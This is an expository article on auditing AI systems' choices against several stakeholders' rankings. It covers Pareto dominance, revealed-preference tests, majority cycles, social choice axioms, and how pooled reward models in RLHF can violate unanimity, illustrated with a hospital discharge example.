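# Auditing AI choices against several stakeholders' value rankings

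## Choices, rankings and what an audit compares

Many AI systems make choices on behalf of several people who want different things. An auditor can compare such a system's choices with each person's ranking of the options and check whether the system ever passed over an option that everyone would have preferred. The methods for doing this are mostly older than the systems and come from the mathematics of orderings and from economics. In economics, the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, is about what an observer can learn about people's preferences from their choices alone. AI researchers have adopted these methods for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

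### A hospital with four discharge plans

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to recommend how a patient should leave the ward. There are four discharge plans, A, B, C and D, and three people with a stake in the matter, who rank the plans like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A | B | C | D |
| Clinician | B | C | A | D |
| Manager | C | A | B | D |

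A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. On most days the assistant picks from all four plans, but if plan A needs a home nurse and no nurse is free, the menu shrinks to B, C and D. Four plans make eleven possible menus with at least two options. A *choice record* lists the menus the assistant faced and what it chose from each, and an audit compares this record with the rankings.

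The comparison uses definitions from Demuynck (2011), *The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior*. An ordering is *transitive* if, whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. A *complete ranking* is a transitive ordering that places every option above or below every other, with no ties. Each row of the table is a complete ranking. A *partial ranking* is also transitive, but it leaves some pairs uncompared.

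The three rankings together produce a fourth ordering, the *unanimity relation*, which ranks one option above another exactly when every stakeholder does. In symbols, for K stakeholders, x ≻ y if and only if x ≻ₖ y for every k from 1 to K. Economists call this Pareto dominance. The hospital's four plans form six pairs. All three people rank A, B and C above D. The clinician disagrees with the other two on A against B, the manager on B against C, and the patient on A against C. The unanimity relation therefore contains only the three comparisons with D, so it is a partial ranking even though each stakeholder's ranking is complete.

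An option is *dominated* when the menu contains another option that every stakeholder ranks above it. That other option must be the same for every stakeholder. For example, if one person ranks three plans A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A, neither ranks C first, but C is not dominated because neither A nor B is above it in both rankings. The options that are not dominated form the menu's *Pareto set*. In the full menu, D is dominated, so the Pareto set is A, B and C. In the menu of A and D, the Pareto set is A alone.

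*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that the literature more often discusses values as the aggregate of a group, such as the users or developers of a system, than as something individuals hold. Merging the three rankings into one would simplify the audit but lose information. If each plan gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A, B and C all finish on six. The merged ranking is then a three-way tie, although none of the three people is indifferent between any two plans. The unanimity relation avoids this particular mistake because it treats A, B and C as disputed, not as equally good.

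### From values to plans

People are more likely to rank values than discharge plans. The patient might say that her privacy matters more to her than getting home quickly. An auditor cannot compare that ranking with the choice record until someone works out what it implies for the plans. If plan A brings a nurse to the house every day and plan B puts a monitor in the bedroom, her ranking does not settle which plan serves her privacy better.

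Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read and annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for that order, so it is a poor guide to how the same person would judge an option she has not yet seen. This objection matters less for an audit of past choices, because the options are already known. But someone still has to work out the patient's ranking from her reasons before the audit starts.

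*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives one formal account of how a person's values produce a ranking of options. The account has two layers. The first, called the grounding, scores every option on each value separately, which gives one ordering of the options per value. The second is a function that combines those scores into a single ordering for the person, called the person's value system.

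Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (time, counted negatively) and −2.0 on sustainability (fuel). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver prefers the motorway, even though it is less efficient and the driver ranks efficiency higher, because its advantage on fuel outweighs the small loss of time.

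On the ward, too, an auditor who knew only that the patient puts privacy above speed would raise false alarms by marking the assistant down each time it recommended the less private plan. The result also depends on the units of measurement, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn, and "twice as important" has no fixed meaning until someone has set the scales. If time is measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores become −3.6 and −4.2, and with the weights still at two and one, the city route wins by −9.2 to −9.6.

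People can differ in what they think each value means for the options, or in how they weigh the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that members of a society largely agree on the meanings and differ in the weights. A later paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), keeps this assumption and gives medicine as a real domain where such a near-consensus exists. That is plausible for a principle like doing the patient good, but it is less obvious that a patient and a ward manager mean the same thing by privacy in the patient's bedroom.

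A weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or ties them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, a person first evaluates the options against each value, then commensurates (trades the values off against one another as far as she can), then decides. If she cannot make the trade-off, the pair stays unranked and her ranking is partial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. The three people in the hospital have complete rankings, which keeps the basic case simple.

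The audit starts from the finished rankings of plans, which limits what it can diagnose. If the assistant recommends a plan that goes against the patient's ranking, the auditor can see the conflict but can't tell from the comparison whether the assistant misjudged which plan is more private or gave privacy too little weight.

### Two questions for an auditor

The question an auditor can ask depends on what she knows. If she knows the rankings, perhaps because the patient, the clinician and the manager each filled in a form, she can ask whether the assistant's choices respect them. If the assistant recommended D from the full menu, it failed, because all three people prefer every other plan to D.

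At other times she has only the choice record. The assistant's supplier may claim that the assistant balances the interests of three parties but be unable to produce anyone's ranking. The auditor can then ask whether any set of rankings could explain the record. Demuynck studies whether, given the choices of a coalition of people who choose together, each member can be assigned a ranking that makes those choices Pareto optimal. A *decomposition* of the record is a list of rankings that reproduces it under a stated rule.

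A record can fail against the stakeholders' known rankings and still be explained by some other set of rankings. For example, an assistant that recommends D whenever D is on the menu fails against the known rankings every time another plan was available, but three imaginary stakeholders who all rank D first would explain its recommendations. A decomposition therefore shows that a record is consistent with some group's wishes, but not necessarily those of the group on the ward. If the real rankings explain a record, a decomposition always exists, because the real rankings supply one.

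Even when a decomposition exists, it may be one of many. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a system's or a person's goals from behaviour, has the same problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour.

The second question also takes more computing. Four plans allow 24 complete rankings, so there are 24³ = 13,824 ways to assign one to each of three stakeholders, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With ten plans, there are about 48 billion billion ways. Better methods exist than trying every combination, but none is known to be reliably fast for some versions of the question, because those versions are *NP-complete*. A problem is NP-complete when a proposed solution is quick to check and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Every known method for solving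 NP-complete problems takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

### One recommendation or every acceptable one

A choice record is either a *single-choice record*, in which the assistant names one option per menu, or a *full-set record*, in which it names every option it finds acceptable. Given the full menu, an assistant that follows the unanimity relation would name A, B and C in a full-set record, but only one of them in a single-choice record.

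An omission means something different in each kind of record. If the assistant names A and C from the full menu in a full-set record, leaving out B implies that some plan on the menu is better than B for everybody. That is false because no plan dominates B, so the record fails. In a single-choice record, the assistant can name only one plan, so naming A doesn't imply that any plan is better than B for everybody.

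Demuynck separates the two cases for this reason, and notes that a group that settles its differences by bargaining will normally reach one Pareto optimal outcome without revealing the others. An assistant that issues one recommendation at a time is in the same position. How much an auditor can refute depends heavily on which kind of record she has. Single-choice records are easier to collect, but they are weaker evidence.

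*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) distinguishes two ways to read a full-set record with two options. On the traditional reading, the chooser is indifferent between them. On the more general reading, she cannot compare them, and means only that nothing else on the menu beats either. The second reading is the natural one for an assistant with several stakeholders, whose two options are both acceptable because the stakeholders disagree about them.

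### What a single ranking can explain

An auditor should check whether one ranking explains a record before looking for three. If the record gives a single choice from every menu, one complete ranking explains it if and only if the assistant's choice from a menu never changes when other options are removed. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) calls this condition Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) calls it property α and credits the result to Amartya Sen's work of 1971.

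If the assistant always chooses the plan highest in a fixed ranking, its choices satisfy the condition, because the best of four plans is still the best after one of the others is removed. Conversely, if its choices satisfy the condition, we can build a ranking from the record that matches them. The plan chosen from the full menu goes first, the plan chosen from the remaining plans goes second, and so on until no plans remain. On any given menu, the highest-ranked plan, x, took its place in the ranking while every other plan on that menu was still available. The assistant therefore chose x from a menu that contained all of these plans, so by the condition it also chooses x from the given menu.

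If the assistant picks C from the full menu, A from A, B and D, and B from B and D, the construction gives the ranking C, A, B, D. This is the same as the manager's ranking, so an auditor might question whose interests the assistant serves.

Suppose instead that the assistant recommends A from the full menu, but B when plan D is unavailable. Removing an option it had not recommended has changed its recommendation, so no single ranking can explain both choices. This need not be a fault. Kalai and colleagues cite an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, in which a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, because he takes the frog's legs as a sign of the kitchen's quality. Similarly, if a hospital offers a discharge plan only when a specialist team is on duty, the plan's availability could indicate that the team is there.

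The words "all menus" matter in this test. Imagine a record with only three entries: A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. (A majority vote among the three stakeholders on each pair would produce exactly this.) No menu in the record contains another, so the condition has nothing to catch, and still no ranking fits, because the choices run in a circle. For records with gaps there is a more general test, due to Marcel Richter in 1966, which Demuynck describes in three steps:

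1. Note that one option is revealed preferred to another whenever the assistant chose the first while the second was available.
2. Extend this by transitivity, so that A over B and B over C gives A over C.
3. Look for a contradiction, meaning a pair where the extended relation puts one option over another although the assistant once chose the second and turned the first down.

In the three-entry record, the second step ranks A above C, but the third shows that the assistant chose C and rejected A. This test is quick even for long records, unlike the search for several rankings.

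If ties are allowed, one ranking explains a full-set record over all menus exactly when the record satisfies property α and also a second condition, property β. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* set out this result. Property β says that if the assistant finds two options equally acceptable on a small menu, it must accept both or neither when more options are added. The hospital's full-set record under the unanimity rule satisfies both properties, because the assistant accepts A, B and C wherever they appear and accepts D only when there is nothing else. One person who was indifferent between A, B and C and liked D less would have produced the same record as a patient, a clinician and a manager who disagree about nearly everything.

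## Checking choices when every ranking is known

When the patient, the clinician and the manager have each handed in a ranking, an auditor can go through the choice record one menu at a time and look for dominated choices. For each menu she does this:

1. Take the plan the assistant chose and compare it with another plan on the menu.
2. If even one stakeholder ranks the chosen plan higher, set the other plan aside and try the next one.
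3. If every stakeholder ranks the other plan higher, report a failure and name that plan as the witness.
4. If no plan on the menu turns out to be a witness, the choice passes.

Naming a witness makes a failure easy to confirm. If the assistant picked D when C was available, the report names C as the witness, and the three people only have to confirm that they each prefer C to D.

With K stakeholders and m plans on the menu, the test takes at most K(m − 1) comparisons. That is nine for the hospital's full menu, and 51 for a record with one choice from each of the eleven menus. For a long record, it takes less work to compute the unanimity relation once and then look up each choice. Computing the relation takes 18 comparisons (three people, six pairs). In a full-set record, the auditor must also find a witness against every plan the assistant left out.

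*SimTIO* (2026) describes such an audit for a system that uses a language model to search for ways to improve traffic. The auditors compare the selected plan with every other feasible candidate on four measured gains over doing nothing, which take the place of people's rankings in the hospital example. A simulator has already measured the candidates, so the audit needs no further simulations or calls to the language model. Nobody has to decide how to weigh the gains against each other.

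The test is this quick only if the auditor has a list of the options. An assistant assigning ten patients to ten nurses, one to each, has 3,628,800 ways to do it, and any of them could be a witness. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) studies votes over pairings like these and shows that checking whether a pairing is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete under most of the voter preference models it considers. A witness is still quick to check once someone finds it, but there is no known fast method for confirming that none exists.

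### When people are indifferent

The three rankings have no ties. Suppose instead that the manager is indifferent between plans A and D, and the assistant picks D from a menu of those two. The patient and the clinician both prefer A. Whether D passes depends on how the auditor treats the manager's indifference.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define both rules in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. Under *unanimity*, a witness must be strictly better for everyone, so D passes. Under *Pareto efficiency*, a witness need only be strictly better for at least one person and no worse for anyone else, so D fails. Every choice that fails unanimity also fails Pareto efficiency, and the two rules agree when nobody's ranking has ties.

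The difference is large if people tick the plans they find acceptable instead of ranking them. A plan with even one tick passes unanimity, because the person who ticked it prefers no other plan. A manager who ticks every box, perhaps because she is in a hurry, therefore makes every plan pass. Under Pareto efficiency, her form would have no effect, and the other two people's preferences would decide which plans pass. Pareto efficiency is therefore the better rule for an audit with ties, provided a tie means the person doesn't mind which plan is chosen.

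### Measuring how each person fared

The test gives one verdict per choice, and a pass doesn't show who got what they wanted. For that, the auditor can count how many plans on the menu each person ranks above the chosen one. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) use this count in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, where they call it the number of swaps, since it is how many plans would have to change places with the chosen one to put it on top. They use it to find the ranking that comes closest to explaining a person's choices. Here the rankings are known and the auditor only has to count. For the full menu, the counts are:

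| Plan chosen | Patient | Clinician | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding up each row would leave A, B and C tied, as awarding points for each place did, so the individual counts are more useful, especially over many menus. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking whether a system keeps disregarding the same people over a long series of decisions. Their example is a chatbot that advises school leavers on degrees and repeatedly omits a university that offers suitable ones. One omission could be reasonable, but a pattern of them is unfair to that university. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a clinician whose count is two every week.

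If the menus contain only two plans each, the auditor can report the share of choices that match each person's ranking. This is easy to explain, but it treats all disagreements as equally serious. Suppose the patient scores A at 10, B at 9, C at 2 and the fourth plan at 0. She falls one point short of her best option if the assistant picks B and eight points short if it picks C, although the number of plans she prefers to the chosen one only rises from one to two.

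To measure a shortfall, the auditor needs scores as well as rankings. Scores from different people may not be on the same scale, so an eight-point shortfall for the patient isn't necessarily worse than a five-point shortfall for the manager. The auditor can more safely compare shortfalls for the same person, for example before and after the hospital updates the assistant.

### A record that runs in a circle

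Consider again the record in which the assistant chooses A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. The stakeholders disagree about all three pairs, so there is no witness against any of the choices and the record passes. Each person's ranking also matches two of the three choices:

| Menu | Choice | Patient | Clinician | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | agrees | disagrees | agrees |
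| B, C | B | agrees | agrees | disagrees |
| A, C | C | disagrees | agrees | agrees |

No complete ranking fits the whole record, so the best possible score is two out of three. If we leave D aside, only the patient's, the clinician's and the manager's rankings reach it. Apesteguia and Ballester's method for finding the closest ranking would end in a three-way tie.

The choices in this record can lead the assistant in a circle, even though the record looks good by every measure so far and a majority supports each choice. Suppose a patient is assigned to plan A and plan C becomes available. Choosing between A and C, the assistant switches her to C. It then chooses B over C, and finally A over B. She is back on plan A after three changes, each supported by two out of three people. An auditor who looks at one menu at a time will not notice that the changes form a cycle.

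This is a *majority cycle*, also called a Condorcet cycle. It can arise even when everyone's values are consistent. Similarly, the assistant's choices might be circular because it follows different people's rankings on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose circular choices could come from a mixture of orderings that are each coherent.

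A stricter audit would fail any choice when a majority preferred another option, but sometimes no option can pass that test. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a language model should return the majority's preferred response when there is one. The hospital's full menu has no such option, because a majority prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so every plan would fail. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, note that because of such cycles, no voting rule can always avoid options that lose to another by majority.

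They discuss a weaker requirement based on the *Schwartz set*, the smallest group of options that no option outside the group beats. In the hospital example this is A, B and C, the same as the Pareto set, so using it doesn't help the auditor there. They also consider comparing the positions that options hold, regardless of who ranked them there. One option does at least as well as another if at least as many people rank it first, at least as many rank it first or second, and so on. This comparison never produces a cycle, but it can't rank every pair of options. In the hospital example it ties A, B and C, because each is ranked first once, second once and third once.

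Cycles should be a bigger problem for systems with more options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with a fixed number of labelers, the probability that one response beats every other by majority falls to zero as the number of possible responses grows. Labelers are the people whose judgements developers use to train a language model. The proof assumes that more than half of them rank responses according to a standard random model, so it doesn't apply to every real group, but a language model can choose from a practically unlimited number of responses.

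### What a pass leaves open

An assistant that always obeys the patient passes the test on every menu, because a witness would have to be better than the chosen plan for everyone, and the patient already has her favourite. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else. The individual counts reveal the problem, since over one choice from each of the eleven menus, the assistant turned down 0 plans that were better for the patient, 8 that were better for the clinician and 6 that were better for the manager.

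One might hope to exclude such an assistant by also requiring its choices to be consistent, which would catch the circular record too. But a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 shows that this can backfire. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise it. Arrow considered methods for turning people's rankings into a single group ranking, and required four things of them:

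- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

If there are at least three options, the only methods that meet all four requirements are dictatorships, in which the group ranking follows one person's strict preferences no matter what the others want. An auditor who insisted on all four would therefore fail every system except the kind she was trying to exclude. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that it is the last requirement that has to give way. (It is also called Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, but it is not the same as the condition of that name for a single chooser.)

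An assistant can also pass the test by picking arbitrarily from the Pareto set. There are 20,736 ways to choose one plan from each of the hospital's eleven menus, and 576 of them, or one in 36, pass. The rest fail only because the assistant chose D at least once when another plan was available. The test puts no limits on how the assistant chooses among A, B and C, and only six of the 576 passing records could come from a single complete ranking.

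Systems that combine people's preferences carefully can choose different options and still all pass the dominated-choice test. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank the options A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine B, C, A, four C, A, B, and two C, B, A. The Borda count, which awards points for each position, picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which in this case ignores the narrowest of three majorities that form a cycle, picks B. Every option is some voter's favourite, so none is dominated, and the auditor can't use the test to decide which method to prefer.

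### Why rankings alone can't narrow the choice

An obvious way to choose between undominated plans is to add up everyone's scores and take the highest total. If the auditor knew the scores, she could check whether the assistant had done this. With only the rankings, she can't rule out any undominated plan.

In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study systems that generate many candidate answers, score each one with two verifiers (models that each check one requirement), and select the candidate with the highest sum. An audit of one verifier often checks only how it ranks the candidates, so stretching or compressing its scores without changing their order doesn't affect the audit's result. They prove that, across all such rescalings of one verifier's scores, the candidates that can be selected are exactly the Pareto set. The mathematics is the same if the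 scores come from two people.

A dominated candidate cannot win, because some other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one, and so has a higher total under any rescaling. Any undominated candidate can win if the first score is rescaled to be nearly flat except for a very large jump just below that candidate's own score. Every candidate below the jump then has a much lower total. The other candidates above the jump gain almost nothing on the first score, and they must all be worse on the second, or they would dominate the chosen candidate. The chosen candidate therefore has the highest total.

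Suppose the patient scores three plans at 0, 4 and 10, and the clinician scores them at 10, 4 and 0. The totals are 10, 8 and 10, so the middle plan, a compromise, loses. Changing the patient's weight doesn't help, because one of the extreme plans always scores higher. But if the patient scored the compromise at 9, the totals would be 10, 13 and 10, and it would win even though her ranking hadn't changed. Cieślak and Łubiński show that multiplying one score by a constant can only produce winners on the upper convex hull, the outer edge of the candidates when plotted on a graph. When both people score the compromise at 4, it lies inside that edge.

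A supplier could use this to defend any undominated choice by picking scores that give it the highest total. The defence works for only one menu at a time. Fixed scores put all the plans in a single order, so they can't explain the circular record unless A, B and C have the same total.

A larger Pareto set leaves the assistant more choices that pass the check. If two scores are independent and have no ties, the Pareto set of K candidates has an average size of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. This is because, when the candidates are sorted from best to worst on the first score, the candidate in place i is undominated only if its second score is higher than those of all the candidates before it, which happens with probability 1/i. For 16 candidates, the average is 3.4. With three independent rankings, it rises to 6.5, so an assistant that ignored all three stakeholders and chose at random would pass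 about 41% of the time.

Real scores tend to agree more than this. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, the language model Llama wrote 16 candidate programs for processing heart signals for each request. The average Pareto set had 2.3 members, partly because some candidates were duplicates and partly because the two scores were correlated. Even so, the selected program could meet the full specification for anywhere from 33% to 54% of requests, depending on how they rescaled one score for each request. When they chose a single weight by checking results on separate data, they came within two percentage points of the best common weight they tried. They had to check how well the selected programs worked because further auditing of the order within each score could not have shown how to weigh the scores.

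### Testing how the system responds to preferences

All of this takes the choice record as given. If the auditor can also run the assistant herself, she can change the stakeholders' preferences and see how its choices change. Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for this that treats an AI system as a *social choice function*, which takes an input X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n stakeholders and returns an outcome Y. Stakeholders include everyone the system affects except the company that controls it. The auditor then tests the system against axioms, the properties that voting theorists use to judge voting rules.

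These axioms include unanimity and Pareto efficiency. Another, *anonymity*, requires that the outcome not depend on which stakeholder holds which preferences. *Participation* requires that nobody gets a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Some voting rules violate participation, and an AI system could too, for instance if it pursued some other goal at people's expense by using what they had told it.

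Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. They offer participation as a first step towards guaranteeing that people have some influence, but a system that ignores everyone satisfies that as well, since speaking up changes nothing and so never makes anyone worse off. The axioms are more informative in combination:

| Axiom | Assistant that ignores everyone | Assistant that always obeys the patient |
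|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | can fail | passes |
| Pareto efficiency | can fail | passes if she has no ties |
| Anonymity | passes | fails |
| Participation | passes | passes |

An assistant that always recommends the first available plan in alphabetical order would have the same choice record as one that obeys the patient, because her ranking happens to be A, B, C, D. To tell them apart, the auditor can swap the patient's form with the manager's and run the full menu again. The obedient assistant switches from A to C, which violates anonymity, while the alphabetical assistant still recommends A. If the auditor then enters forms on which all three people rank A last, the alphabetical assistant recommends A again, which violates unanimity.

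Failing anonymity isn't always a fault. Bachmann and colleagues note that a system may affect some people more than others, and that the people it affects more may deserve more weight. For example, a patient has more at stake in her own discharge than the ward manager does. Bachmann and colleagues also propose a majority criterion, under which a system should not choose an outcome if a majority prefers another available one. No assistant could satisfy the criterion as they formulate it on the hospital's full menu, because of the majority cycle.

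AI systems are complicated and often give different outputs for the same input, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system violates an axiom rather than requiring that it never does. Unanimity and Pareto efficiency are also harder to check because nobody can list every possible output of a chatbot. One solution is to sample alternative outputs, or ask stakeholders to suggest some, and check whether any is a witness against the actual output. If 1% of the possible outputs are witnesses, a random sample of 100 will include at least one about 63% of the time. A witness proves a violation, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

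Bachmann and colleagues consider it more practical to run the system once with the stakeholders' preferences and once without. If everyone prefers the output made without those preferences, collecting them has made things worse. Someone still has to judge which output each person prefers. The researchers expect that developers will often use a reward model for this, which is a program trained to predict people's judgements. However, a reward model trained on several people's comparisons can itself violate unanimity.

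## How trained reward models can break unanimity

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rarely have anyone's full ranking. They show people two responses at a time, ask which is better, and use the pooled answers to fit a reward model that gives every possible response one score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that these scores can violate unanimity by ranking an option below one that everybody likes less.

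### Fitting one reward to many people

The usual method is based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

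Developers fit the model by choosing the rewards that make the collected answers jointly most probable. This is the same as minimising a total loss, to which each answer adds log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))). The sum does not record who gave which answer, so two out of three people preferring A to B has the same effect as one person picking A two times out of three. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

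Pooling alone doesn't break unanimity. Halpern and colleagues prove that if each option can have any reward, the best-fitting rewards rank the options by Borda score, which here means the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. If everyone ranks a above b, then anyone who prefers b to a third option also prefers a to it, so a has the higher Borda score. In the hospital example, the fit would give A, B and C equal rewards and push D's reward down without limit, because nobody prefers D to anything.

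### Rewards that depend on features

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared yet, so it can't rely on a separate reward for each option. Instead, it calculates the reward from an option's *features*, a list of numbers that describe it. In the simplest case the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features: r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … A language model already turns text into such a list, called an embedding. If developers keep the embedding fixed and train only a final layer of weights, the reward is linear in the embedding.

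Ge and colleagues call the problem of combining rankings under this restriction *linear social choice*. They assume that each person's ranking also comes from some set of weights, so the model can represent every individual's ranking.

A linear reward can't represent every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three options with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight on the feature ranks the options in one order, and a negative weight reverses it. No weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings.

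### A counterexample with six options

The counterexample from 2024 has six options, grouped into three pairs of nearly identical options, such as three discharge plans that each come with a morning or an afternoon visit. Two thirds of the people rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other third rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 possible pairs, but everyone prefers c′ to c.

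Ge and colleagues prove that the fit goes wrong whenever the paired options are close enough together, but they don't work through particular distances. The features below are one example where the fit goes wrong. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.422 and the second about 0.086.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
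| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

The model scores c above c′ and predicts that only 49% of people would prefer c′, when in fact all of them do.

A linear reward could have got this right. Weights of 1 and 4 reproduce the larger group's ranking, weights of −1 and 0 reproduce the smaller group's, and both put c′ above c. (The original proof gives the larger group weights of 1 and 1, which would put c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a wrong value and that correcting it saves the result.)

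We can see why the fit goes wrong by first considering a, b and c without the copies. If we could choose their rewards freely, the best fit would be 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Weights of 0.47 and 0 produce exactly these rewards, so the second feature has no effect. Adding the copies back changes the weights only a little. But c′ is 0.1 lower than c on the first feature and only 0.05 higher on the second, so it can't score higher unless the second weight is more than twice the first. Such weights would fit the other pairs worse and would barely reduce the loss on c and c′. Because these two are so close together, their loss is 0.71 in the wrong order and would be 0.69 if they were level.

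An auditor could easily miss this failure in a choice record. Six options make 57 menus of two or more, and an assistant that always picked the highest reward would pass the dominated-choice test on all of them except the menu containing only c and c′. If the auditor can see the scores, she can compare those two directly.

Small errors in the reward can also grow during the next stage of training. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the standard method, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. At β = 50, a language model that was equally likely to produce c and c′ would become more than six times as likely to produce c as c′.

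### Which assumption causes the failure

Changing the loss function doesn't help. The theorem covers every convex loss that never decreases as the error grows, as long as a correct order can have a lower loss than a tie. That includes the Bradley-Terry and hinge losses. Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't help either, since the counterexample already uses everyone's complete ranking.

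The failure comes from the restriction on the rewards, combined with disagreement. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement limits the size of the weights. With only one person, the fit could bring the loss on every pair towards zero by taking weights that reproduce her ranking and scaling them up indefinitely. When people disagree, a large difference in reward adds a large loss from whoever holds the opposite view, so the weights stay small. They are then fitted mainly to comparisons that are common or that involve very different options. To show that the limit matters, Hollender and Kraiczy fix the size of the weights directly, and the fit can then reverse a preference even with only one voter.

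They prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample for degree d uses three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is four options for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any particular set of options, but unanimity can still fail for that degree on a larger set. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

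*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes between errors caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart and errors that no single reward could avoid. A majority cycle like the hospital's causes the second kind, because reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. A breach of unanimity is never the second kind. The unanimity relation has no cycles, so if each option could have its own reward, some set of rewards would always respect it.

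### Rules that keep unanimity, and their costs

Micha (2025), *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, is a one-page abstract for the AAAI conference with the same title as the 2024 paper. It compares methods that turn people's rankings into a reward function, using the 2024 proofs rather than experiments. Its two main axioms are unanimity, which it calls Pareto optimality, and *pairwise majority consistency*. The second requires a method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the model can represent such a ranking. With linear rewards, the Bradley-Terry method fails both axioms. In the counterexample, pairwise majority consistency requires it to return the larger group's ranking, but it does not.

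One possible fix is to fit the reward model only to the majority's preference on each pair, so that it is no longer penalized for disagreeing with a minority. Ge and colleagues show that this achieves majority consistency but not unanimity. No linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can guarantee unanimity, because it treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51 to 49 split.

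Their own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, satisfies both axioms. It gives each option one point for every other option it beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option with the most points among those that some linear reward could put there while respecting all the unanimous pairs. In the hospital, A, B and C have two points each and D has none. If a linear reward can represent the possible orders, D comes last and the rule breaks the tie between A, B and C arbitrarily. The rule also puts an option first whenever a majority of people rank it first, and a winning option never loses its place because someone ranks it higher.

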